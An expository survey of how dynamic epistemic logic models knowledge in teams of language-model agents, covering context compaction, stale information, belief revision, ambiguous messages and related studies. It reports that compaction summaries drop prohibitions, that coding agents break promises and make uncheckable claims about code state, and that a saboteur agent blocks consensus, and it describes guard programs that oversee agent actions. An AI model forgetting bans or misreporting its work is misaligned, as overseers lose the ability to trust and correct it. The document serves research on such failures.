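- **Synchronicity.** If an agent cannot tell h from h′, both contain the same number of events.
- **Perfect recall.** If an agent cannot tell he from h′f, it could not tell h from h′ either.
- **Local no miracles.** Suppose an agent cannot tell h₁e from h₂f. Then for any h and h′ that it cannot tell apart, it also cannot tell he from h′f, provided that both can occur and a chain of links connects h₁ to h.

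The condition on facts is unnecessary if events can have postconditions. This version of the theorem lets the permitted sequences of events depend on the starting world. If the sequences must be the same for every starting world, then the same events must also be possible after any two histories that are connected by a chain of links and are duplicates under bisimulation. To show that the conditions are sufficient in this case, van Benthem and colleagues also assume that each event can happen after only finitely many histories of a given length.

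Their proof builds the action models from the histories. The action model for step j contains every event that occurs at that step in some history. An agent's relation links two events if the agent cannot tell apart some pair of histories ending in them. Product update then recovers the original links between histories. Perfect recall ensures that it doesn't miss any, and the no-miracles condition ensures that it doesn't add any.

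The two directions of the fourth reduction axiom correspond to perfect recall and no miracles. If agent a knows before event e that φ will be true after e, and after any event a cannot tell apart from e, then perfect recall ensures that a knows φ once e has occurred. Conversely, if a knows φ after e, then no miracles implies that a already knew φ would be true after e or any event it cannot tell apart from e.

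No miracles is also why agent b could not learn the build result from a single arrival event in the earlier example. It could not tell w from v before that event, so it could not tell them apart afterwards.

An AI agent would meet all three conditions if every event added a line to its context, even a blank one, if the event determined the line's content, and if nothing ever deleted a line. The modeller can satisfy the second of these requirements by describing events in enough detail, but the other two depend on how the agent works.

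### An agent whose context has been cut

Context windows have a limited size. When an agent's text approaches the limit, the software usually has a model summarise the work so far and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the shortened text becomes part of the agent's new internal state, and that whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in later steps. *KVMem* (2026) expresses this loss as C(H₁) = C(H₂), meaning that two different histories H₁ and H₂ can have the same compacted text.

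Suppose a model has two worlds, w and v, and let r be "the coordinator's starting prompt told agent b not to touch the database", which is true at w and false at v. Agent b has read its prompt, so it has no link between w and v. Later, compaction produces a summary that doesn't mention the database, and b would have had the same summary without the ban. Its local state is now the same in both worlds, so a correct model must link them for b.

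Product update cannot do this, because it links (w, e) to (v, f) for b only if b already had a link from w to v. No action model will work, however many events it has. A program using product update would still report that b knows about the ban.

The modeller can partly work around this with postconditions, by pretending that an event may have changed r and that b can't tell whether it did. Afterwards, b no longer knows r, but still knows any other fact that separated w from v, such as "the coordinator was worried about the database", unless the modeller alters that fact too. The modeller would therefore need a list of everything the summary left out, including facts about what other agents knew.

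Summaries do leave out rules of this kind. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied agents that had to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. The starting prompt gave three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the instructions for writing summaries said to keep constraints. Each summary builds on the last one, so a lost rule does not come back unless someone repeats it. The models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73.

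Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary left out 19% of them:

| Type of instruction | Share left out |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

An agent can often use its files to work out what it was building, but a ban that appeared only in the conversation is lost. The error in our example is therefore serious for an overseer who wants to know whether b knowingly broke a rule.

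On the wide reading of local state, b can keep perfect recall if the software saves the whole conversation to a file before each compaction, because b could still look up the ban and so never loses the distinction. Salle and colleagues gave agents such a file and told them where it was. The agents' scores did not improve beyond the margin of error, and on one benchmark GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent can therefore have perfect recall on the wide reading and make no use of what it "recalls". The narrow reading requires a method that can add links, such as the pattern models that store local states, or recomputation from the logs.

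### Does every agent have to count the events?

Synchronicity seems just as unrealistic, because agent b has no reason to know how many messages a and c have exchanged. But Dégremont, Löwe and Witzel argue in *The synchronicity of dynamic epistemic logic* that this condition comes from how van Benthem and colleagues translated action models into histories, and that dynamic epistemic logic itself does not require it.

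Their simplest example has one world, w, and one event, e, which can always happen. After the event, the epistemic model has the same structure as before. The standard translation never links histories of different lengths, so every agent can tell w from (w, e) and knows that something has happened, even though the action model doesn't specify this. Dégremont and colleagues give another translation, which links the two histories for any agent whose knowledge is otherwise unchanged. They prove a similar theorem for this translation, but replace synchronicity with roughly the opposite condition, that an agent never notices an event that leaves the rest of its knowledge as it was.

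Perfect recall holds under both translations, in a form that does not assume a shared count of events. Dégremont and colleagues attribute it to product update, which can only remove uncertainty about what was true before the event. Their reply therefore removes the need to assume a common clock, but it does not solve the problem of lost context.

They also suggest a compromise, in which the modeller specifies which agents hear a "clock tick" at each event. In our team, an agent could hear a tick whenever it reads or writes something, but not when the others exchange messages.

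This helps only in some cases, because an agent can miss an event only if it already considered the consequences possible. In the four-world model, b is sure before step 3 that c does not know the format and sure afterwards that c does, so b notices the event under either translation. The modeller still needs the eight-world version, with *no answer yet* as an extra event. Once b is unsure whether c has the answer, further delays can pass without b noticing.

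Dégremont and colleagues add that who uses the model matters. If an agent uses product update for its own reasoning, something must have prompted it to perform the update, so it knows that an event occurred. The translation without a common clock suits an outside observer tracking several agents.

### Working from old information

Agents that work at the same time often act on outdated information. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties that language-model teams share with networks of computers: each agent sees only part of the whole, agents communicate by messages, they work simultaneously, and any of them can fail. Halpern and Moses developed their account of knowledge for these conditions.

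Mieczkowski and colleagues tested teams of up to five agents on coding jobs with twenty subtasks each. All the agents in a team used the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. In one condition, each agent received its subtasks in advance. In the other, the agents chose subtasks themselves and coordinated by messages:

| | Subtasks assigned in advance | Agents choose for themselves |
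|---|---|---|
| Median number of failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Median speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |

The self-organising teams were typically slower than a single agent. Their members edited the same file at the same time, overwrote files a teammate had finished, and started on functions before the parts they depended on existed. One would expect these errors from agents with an outdated view of the project. But the experiment varied who assigned the work, not what each agent had read, so it doesn't show how many of the failures came from stale information.

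Mediratta and colleagues looked more closely at the messages in a study that gave two agents separate requests for changes to the same code. When the requests called for conflicting edits, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests satisfied them in 62% of cases. Two agents working in parallel without knowing about each other did so in 16%. Adding a message channel raised this to between 20% and 32%, depending on the type of channel and the instructions. The agents usually wrote about the right topics, but they often read messages too late or not at all. An action model that treats sending as receiving would therefore overstate what the agents knew.

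Epistemic models can represent stale information. Suppose agent b read a file at ten o'clock and agent a may have changed it since. B's local state is compatible with the file having changed and with it having stayed the same, so b does not know what the file says now. But an AI agent may act as though the file is unchanged. To predict what it will do, we have to model what it assumes, which can be false.

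### Messages that are not true

Coding agents can form false beliefs by relying on each other's promises. *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for pairs of coding agents, found that agents break explicit promises and make claims about the state of the code that their partners cannot check. *AECP* (2026) describes the result as a commitment failure, in which one agent doesn't make a change it promised while the other assumes that the change is in place.

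Agent a tells b that *lookup* returns a list, but in the actual world, v, the finished function returns a dictionary. If b trusts a completely, we need two events: a true claim with precondition p and a false claim with precondition ¬p. Agent b takes either one for the true claim. After the update, b's only link from the actual world leads to a world where *lookup* returns a list. Then b runs the function and sees a dictionary. This event can happen only where p is false, so it eliminates the one world b considered possible. Agent b then believes every statement, as agent c did after the secret message about the build.

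Suspicion would prevent this here too, but if b suspects that the claim may be false, b no longer believes a's message in the meantime. If we want b to believe the message and recover when it turns out to be wrong, we need a rule for revising beliefs.

Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, look for such a rule. They start from standard principles for revising one agent's beliefs. For example, the agent should believe the new information afterwards, and its beliefs should not become contradictory unless the new information is itself contradictory. If the new information is consistent with what the agent already believes, the agent should add it and keep its existing beliefs. They adapt these principles, along with principles about repeated revision, to an epistemic model with several agents.

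Their simplest method discards all the agents' beliefs about the facts whenever new information contradicts one of them. It satisfies all the principles for a single revision, but when b sees the dictionary, even a and c lose their beliefs about the facts, though they have seen nothing.

A second method uses an action model with five events. If b doesn't believe the opposite of the new information, the method removes the worlds that conflict with that information, as before. If b does believe the opposite, the method keeps the worlds b considers possible and changes the facts in them as little as necessary. In our example, *lookup* now returns a dictionary in the only world b considers possible, and nothing else in that world changes. The other agents believe the same facts as before. This method also satisfies the principles for a single revision, provided b's beliefs were consistent. Some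 of the principles for repeated revision hold only in special cases.

A third method, with three events, changes the facts in every world the agent considers possible, whether or not the agent believed the opposite. Thielscher and Son state that this satisfies all the principles, but a small example seems to contradict them. Suppose b believes that *lookup* returns a list if and only if the tests expect one, but has no view on whether either is true. If b then learns that *lookup* returns a list, it should conclude that the tests expect a list. But the method takes the world where *lookup* returns a dictionary and the tests expect a dictionary, and changes only what *lookup* returns. Agent b then can't rule out that the tests expect a dictionary, so it has lost its belief that the two match, which the new information did not contradict. The five-event method avoids this by removing that world.

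All three methods handle only new information about facts, so they do not apply when b learns that c does not know the format. But messages between agents are often about who has read or checked something.

### Knowing everything that follows

In all of these models, an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, a property called logical omniscience. Adding belief revision doesn't remove it. Thielscher and Son include it among their principles, and any epistemic model satisfies it.

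Language models don't meet this assumption. An agent can have a function's source code in its context and still misjudge what the function returns. Halpern and Moses define knowledge as just the information in an agent's local state, which answers this objection if we want to show what an agent cannot know. Their definition is also enough for an overseer to judge whether an agent had the information to notice a problem, but not to predict whether the agent will notice it.

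How much this matters depends on the task. In one test by Mediratta and colleagues, each agent received its partner's request word for word and was told to communicate and solve both problems together. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents then succeeded on 56% of the tasks with conflicting edits, close to the 62% for a single agent. Most of the gap disappeared once both agents had the relevant text in context, so for these pairs missing information was a larger problem than failing to use it. The six other combinations of model and software averaged 48%, compared with 60% for a single agent.

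But some pairs agreed on a correct design in their messages and still failed. In some pairs, each agent left the merging to the other. In others, the agents changed variable names or import order, so their edits clashed. *AECP* lists a related problem from *CooperBench*, in which an agent receives its partner's plan but doesn't take it into account. All of these agents knew the plan, by the definition of knowledge.

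### Words that mean different things to different agents

An action model gives each message a fixed content, its precondition, which agents can use if they can identify the event. But messages between language models are ordinary sentences, which can be ambiguous. Mieczkowski and colleagues list this as one of the points where the comparison with distributed systems fails.

Suppose agent a writes "*lookup* is done" as soon as the code exists, while agent b takes "done" to mean that the tests pass too. If b never considers a's usage, b needs a one-way link from the actual event to one with a stronger precondition. Agent b then has a false belief whenever the tests fail. If b is aware of both usages, the model needs an event for each, and b cannot tell them apart. Agent b then learns only that the code exists. Both events are possible in worlds where the tests pass, so each of those worlds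 splits in two.

This handles ambiguities the modeller has anticipated, but it is less clear what to do when meaning shifts during a conversation. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes messages drifting in meaning over several rounds without an obvious error at any step. An action model of this drift would need separate events in each round for every reading an agent might have adopted by then. The paper's evidence for the drift comes from earlier work, and its own experiment, which was on forecasting, didn't measure it.

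Mediratta and colleagues found that, in tasks where two agents had to share an interface, 53% of failures involved code that merged successfully but was inconsistent in a name, a function's inputs and outputs, or the form of some data. Some of these agents had no way to communicate, so not all of the failures were misunderstandings, but they show that agents often make different assumptions about the same code. A modeller who gives the agents a shared vocabulary will miss this.

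### Does everyone know what could have happened?

When b reads nothing from a, what b can conclude depends on what a might have sent. In an ordinary action model, all the agents know the possible events and their preconditions, and know that the others know them. Van Benthem and colleagues point out that if every world permits the same sequences of events, the agents have common knowledge of which sequences are permitted.

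AI agents in a team often lack this knowledge. In Anthropic's system, an agent doesn't see the coordinator's conversation, so agent b may not know what instructions agent a received. Agents can have different tools. A human can also message any agent without going through the coordinator. The agents can look up their teammates' names, and sometimes their roles, in a shared file, but that isn't enough to know everything a teammate might do.

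The version of the theorem in which the permitted sequences can vary between worlds was designed for this situation. Van Benthem and colleagues give an example with two worlds that one agent cannot tell apart. A statement is true in both worlds, but someone can announce it in only one. The agent knows the statement is true but not whether anyone can announce it. If someone does, the agent learns which world is actual, even though it already knew the statement was true.

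For our team, b's uncertainty about a's instructions and tools has to go into the starting model, as its uncertainty about a's reporting policy did earlier. If b is unsure about ten separate yes-or-no features of how a works, the two-world model starts with 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 worlds before anyone has sent a message. b must also be aware of these features. In one setting that Mediratta and colleagues tested, neither agent knew the other existed. A modeller can represent this by giving each agent links only to worlds where it works alone, but the first sign of the other agent would leave it with no possible worlds.

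## What has happened when these models were tried with language-model agents?

No published study appears to have run action models on the logs of a deployed agent system. Searches of preprints found none, though they would miss work published only elsewhere or kept private by companies. Researchers have instead used the logic for smaller tasks around language models, such as supplying the answers to test questions or deciding which actions an agent may take. Others have measured how well groups of agents agree, without working out what the agents know.

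### Writing test questions

Epistemic puzzles are convenient tests because a program can compute the right answers. Sileo and Lernould (2023), in *MindGames*, generated puzzles about small groups of people and used SMCDEL, Gattinger's symbolic model checker, to find the answers. Each puzzle describes what each person can see, adds some public announcements, and asks whether a conclusion follows, such as "Alice can now know whether Bob's forehead is muddy". The conclusions have a modal depth of at most 2. Some puzzles are about muddy foreheads, with or without a mirror in the room. In others, people know only whether they themselves are thirsty, or have seen some of the cards that the others drew.

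The language models of the time did badly. GPT-3 models with up to 174 billion parameters did not consistently beat chance, which was 50% because half the correct answers were "true" and half "false". GPT-4 solved 70% of a sample of 20 puzzles, while two human researchers averaged 94% on a larger sample. But a classifier with 44 million parameters reached 83% after training on 11,200 puzzles. Sileo and Lernould assumed that the puzzles this classifier answered correctly with high confidence contained shortcuts, so a model may score well without reasoning about knowledge.

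Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, tried to separate the two by independently varying the story and who can see whom. Three of their seven stories are well-known puzzles, including the muddy children. They invented the other four, including one in which each gymnast gets a list of which other gymnasts have reached an Olympic final. In the symmetric puzzles, everyone sees everyone else's status but not their own, while in the asymmetric puzzles each person sees the status of a random selection of the others. There are 100 puzzles for each combination of story and symmetry, or 1,400 in all.

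Every puzzle has ten people, and the language model plays one of them. It reads an announcement that at least q people have some property, along with everyone's answers in earlier rounds, and then has to say whether it has the property itself. Gabay and colleagues ask only about the first round in which the model has enough information to work this out, so the right answer is always "yes" or "no", never "I don't know".

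In the symmetric puzzles, if k people have the property, they all find out in round k − q + 1, and the others find out one round later. A model that has learned this formula can answer without tracking what anybody knows. The asymmetric puzzles have no such formula, so the solver lists the possible worlds and, after each round, removes those in which somebody would have answered differently.

The table gives the scores as macro F1, which measures how reliably a model answers "yes" and "no" correctly. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would give about 0.5.

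| Model | Symmetric, known stories | Symmetric, new stories | Asymmetric, known stories | Asymmetric, new stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing the story made little difference in the symmetric puzzles, although earlier studies had found that rewording a problem often confuses language models. In the asymmetric puzzles, even the best scores were not much better than guessing. GPT-5-nano's score of 0.08 is so low that it probably answered "I don't know" most of the time.

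Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models mostly match puzzles to familiar patterns. They acknowledge that the asymmetric puzzles are also harder to work out, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the drop in scores. The puzzles are still small for a program. In every asymmetric puzzle, all ten people hear an announcement that at least eight of them have the property, which leaves 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 possible worlds. All the answers are public, so the number of worlds can only fall. An agent that can run code could solve such a puzzle with a short script, and Gabay and colleagues suggest testing models with tools next.

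The format of the test may also affect the scores. The prompt requires the answer before the explanation, so a model that does not reason before it starts writing has to guess. Gabay and colleagues left five models out of the main comparison because they scored between 46% and 52% on the symmetric muddy children puzzles. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 46%, which is more likely due to the format than to a lack of ability.

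The four language models in the table all date from 2025, and newer ones seem to have no published results on the asymmetric puzzles. The scores are so far weak evidence about the models that agents run on now. Both sets of puzzles also use only public announcements, for which an action model needs just one event, so they don't test whether a language model can keep track of private messages.

### Checking reasoning step by step

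Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DEL-ToM*, use action models with events that some agents miss. They wanted to make small language models better at answering questions about mistaken beliefs. In a typical story, John puts chocolate in a drawer while Mary and Alice watch. He leaves the kitchen, and Mary moves the chocolate to the table. The language model is then asked where Mary thinks John thinks the chocolate is.

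The move is an action model with two events, *moved* and *nothing*. Mary and Alice can tell them apart, but John takes either one to be *nothing*, just as agent c did when it missed the private message about the build. A simulator performs a product update for each sentence and evaluates the nested belief after it:

| Sentence | Where Mary thinks John thinks the chocolate is |
|---|---|
| John, Mary and Alice enter the kitchen | no belief yet |
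| John puts the chocolate in the drawer | drawer |
| John leaves | drawer |
| Mary moves the chocolate to the table | drawer |

These answers provide labels for training. GPT-4o-mini read the same stories and wrote out its reasoning, stating the belief after every sentence. If it wrote "table" after the last sentence, that step got the label "incorrect". Wu and colleagues produced 20,000 examples this way, without human labelling. They used the examples to train a checker, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters that estimates whether a step is correct. Training took less than three hours on a single GPU.

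To answer a new question, a small language model writes up to 1,024 solutions, and the checker scores the steps of each. The program adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. This stage doesn't require an epistemic model, because the checker has learned to imitate the simulator's labels.

The percentages of correct answers for two of the models, by depth of nesting, were:

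| Depth | Qwen3-4B alone | Qwen3-4B with checker | Llama 3.2 3B alone | Llama 3.2 3B with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 68.2 | 85.0 |
| 1 | 79.8 | 85.0 | 52.0 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 79.3 | 90.0 | 43.2 | 82.5 |
| 3 | 70.2 | 82.5 | 37.0 | 82.5 |
| 4 | 46.0 | 65.0 | 36.8 | 75.0 |
| Average | 75.1 | 84.5 | 47.4 | 81.0 |

Choosing the most common answer among the solutions did not help, so the improvement came from the checker, not just the extra attempts. On a separate set of stories written by hand, the checker raised Qwen3-4B's average from 84.4% to 89.4%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved on average but got slightly worse at questions about false beliefs.

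The gains may be overstated. Wu and colleagues tried four ways of combining the step scores into a score for the whole solution and report using the best one "for each instance". If an instance is a single question, choosing the best way requires knowing the right answer.

It is also unclear whether the labels for deep nesting follow the logic. The prompt contains a worked example in which Liam tells everyone in a room the location of some celery. In the example, this changes beliefs only up to depth 2, so Owen's view of what Liam thinks Chloe thinks stays the same. Under product update, beliefs can change at every depth when everybody hears a claim and sees that the others have heard it. If the simulator follows the rule in the prompt, the checker has learned that rule for the deeper questions.

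### Keeping a record of a conversation

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to running the logic on real conversations. Its program checks whether the earlier conversation still supports a language model's next statement. A second language model translates each utterance into one or more of eight operations, such as making an observation, proposing a hypothesis or taking back a claim. Some of these operations are public announcements, which eliminate possible worlds. Others keep all the worlds but make some more plausible, so an agent can change its mind later without being left with no possible worlds.

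The program also records what each claim depends on. In one example, a team uses three assumptions to choose software for shared editing. When one assumption turns out to be false, the program flags that choice but not an unrelated decision about access control.

He and colleagues tested this on streams of facts, 35% to 40% of which were later replaced. Five language models used the record to answer questions about the current facts. They got 94% to 98% of the simple questions right, compared with 46% to 95% when they searched the original text. On questions that required linking several facts, they got 64% to 74% right with the record and 4% to 13% without it.

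These results provide little evidence about epistemic models, because the check only follows the recorded links between claims and never uses the possible worlds. The program also treats every utterance as public, so it can't represent one agent missing a message that another received. He and colleagues mention action models as the tool for that case but do not use them. They took their conversations from benchmarks or wrote them themselves.

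Their experiments do give an idea of how hard it is to turn messages into logical events. Claude Sonnet 4 was given a 13-turn conversation between three engineers looking for a fault, along with definitions of all the operations and regular summaries of the program's records. It identified exactly the right operations 63% of the time. On the four turns where the status of a claim changed or a new possibility came up, it was exactly right 30% of the time, and GPT-4o was exactly right 50% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but a program that tracks agents with product update has to get every event right, because each update starts from the result of the last one.

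Thielscher and Son mention that Davila and colleagues (2024) combine the logic with language models in another way, by planning a program's side of an interaction around what the user believes.

### Deciding which actions to allow

The translation problem disappears if agents can act only in a few fixed ways. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model suggests actions in a fixed format. A separate program, the guard, blocks any action whose precondition is false. It checks preconditions against an exact record of the system's state rather than the language model's summary of what has happened.

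The formal model is about gossip. Each agent starts with one secret, and whenever two agents call each other, they exchange all the secrets they know. A call history is the list of all calls so far. An agent's view of it contains only the agent's own calls and the secrets it had after each one. An agent can't tell two histories apart if its view is the same in both. This is Halpern and Moses's definition, with the view as the local state. Because the view leaves out calls between other agents, agents don't have to keep count of them.

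The view has to include the secrets as well as the calls. Suppose a's only call is with c. If c has already spoken to b, a learns two secrets from the call; otherwise, a learns only one. A list of a's calls would be the same in both cases, but a can tell the cases apart.

In Nasiri and colleagues' example, a may call b only if a doesn't have b's secret yet. This precondition allows the first call and blocks a second one. A precondition that requires a to know that c does not have a's secret shows better why views matter. It holds before any calls, because only a has the secret. It fails after a has called b, even if c has heard nothing, because b could have called c without a's knowledge.

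Nasiri and colleagues also let each agent consider some histories more likely than others, and they say an agent knows something when it assigns it a probability of 1. They prove that changing the probabilities never changes what an agent knows, as long as every possible history keeps a probability above zero. The guard's decisions therefore don't depend on how confident the agents are.

They also give a condition under which the agents reach their goal. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the language model has at least a 10% chance of proposing a call that teaches somebody a new secret. Three agents start with six gaps in their knowledge, two each, and every such call fills at least one. By their theorem, everyone then knows every secret after at most 6 / 0.1 = 60 proposals on average.

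The formal model covers only calls between two agents. The proposed system also has one-way messages and announcements, but Nasiri and colleagues have not defined how these change what agents know. They prove that the guard can always compute whether a precondition is true, but only if the precondition has a single level of K and any sequence of calls can happen. Having a secret counts as a fact, so the guard can check whether a knows that b has a's secret. The theorem doesn't cover whether b knows that a knows this, and it gives no limit on how long a check can take. Nasiri and colleagues report no implementation, though they say experiments are under way.

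### Coordinating agents without computing knowledge

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a working system that has strong guarantees and uses no epistemic model. A message sequence chart is a diagram with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. In this system, a developer writes one workflow for the whole team, and software derives a separate program for each agent from it.

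Calls to language models, tools and people are black boxes in the workflow, so the guarantees hold whatever the language models write, but they don't cover its quality. The main guarantee is that the agents never deadlock, or get stuck waiting for messages that will not come. If the workflow puts a human approval before some action, the separate programs keep that order too. Bollig and colleagues checked all their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

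In one example, a planner writes a plan and decides whether a human reviewer should look at it. Meanwhile, an executor carries out the plan, and an orchestrator combines the result with the reviewer's comments, if there are any. If the executor finishes first, the orchestrator has a result but doesn't know whether comments are still coming, because its local state is the same in both cases. The software solves this by making the planner tell the orchestrator whether it asked for a review.

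Such extra messages are sometimes unavoidable. In another example, one agent tosses a coin until it gets tails, and a second agent must perform one step for each toss. The second agent can't do this correctly unless it is told when to continue and when to stop. The software adds a message wherever an agent could not otherwise tell which part of the workflow comes next. Agents therefore know what the workflow requires, without anyone having to compute their knowledge or maintain a set of worlds that grows from round to round.

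The method assumes that messages between any two agents arrive in the right order. The workflow also has to fix who writes to whom at each stage, which suits a review process better than an open discussion. A language model can write the workflow while the system is running, and the guarantees still hold. But an overseer cannot use the method to find out whether b knew that c had not reviewed the code.

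### Measuring agreement in a group

Guarantees about messages do not show whether the agents come to share a view of the situation. Song and colleagues, whose key-and-door proposal appears in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), want to measure this directly. Several agents would explore a grid, find out the colour of a key and then unlock a door at the same moment. They would talk through a transcript that all of them can read. Song and colleagues would say that the group has approximate common knowledge of the colour when three conditions hold:

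- the agents agree about the colour and about what the others believe;
- they have confirmed this to each other, for example by writing "I know that you know";
- nobody has changed these beliefs for at least three turns.

Song and colleagues plan to compare three kinds of prompt. One lets the agents chat freely, another has them state their own beliefs, and the "epistemic" prompt has them state what others believe and acknowledge what others know. The researchers expect the epistemic prompt to work best, but they have only published the design.

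The comparison favours the epistemic prompt, because that prompt asks for the same confirmations that the experiment counts. The shared transcript also makes the results hard to interpret. If every agent is sure to have read all earlier messages by the start of each round, the content of those messages is already timestamped common knowledge, whether or not anyone confirms it. The experiment would then measure how well the agents use that knowledge. Song and colleagues plan later versions with unreliable communication, where the agents would have to work harder to find out what the others have read.

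*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports results for a simpler task. Each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group has to settle on one of these numbers. No agent has a reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent sends all the others a number and a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

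Of 600 runs in which all the agents were honest, only 41.6% ended in a valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four agents succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. In most of the failed runs, the group ran out of time.

No messages got lost, so these agents had enough information to finish in two rounds. They could have all announced their starting numbers and then switched to the lowest. But that only works if all the agents follow the same rule, and nobody had given them one, so they had to agree on a rule as well as a number.

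Agents reached agreement less often when the prompt mentioned that some of them might be malicious, even though all of them were honest. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 59.1% of runs with this warning and 75.4% without it. When Berdoz and colleagues added one agent that was trying to prevent agreement to a group of eight honest ones, the success rate fell sharply. The saboteur mostly kept the group from finishing and hardly ever tricked it into an invalid agreement.

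Both Qwen models are small and date from 2025. More capable models also have trouble when their partners might follow different rules. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* cites an experiment on this by Hayler and colleagues, in which frontier models played simple games with unfamiliar partners.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that the models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. Two copies of a model are likely to arrive at the same rule without discussing it.

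Communication can make up for the lack of a shared rule. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested this with a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating gives the best result if the others cooperate too but a bad result for anyone who does it alone. The two generals face the same choice. In groups of four different models, no one cooperated without communication. When each player could send a single word beforehand, cooperation rose to 96.7%. In groups made up of two pairs from the same model families, it rose from 52.2% to 100%. If all the players see all the words, what everyone said can become common knowledge, but not that they will act on it. In this small pilot study, the agents nearly always trusted each other anyway.

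*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three ways that lost information can make a group fail: the message format may have no room for it, the sender may leave it out, or the recipient may not use it. In one example, two agents each know the type of one connector, and they must compare the two types to tell whether an order was filled correctly. The agents have distributed knowledge of the answer, and the test is whether they can communicate so that each of them knows it. The study uses probabilities instead of sets of possible worlds. It calculates the best prediction that the combined evidence allows, compares the agents' answers with it, and checks their messages to find where the agents went wrong.
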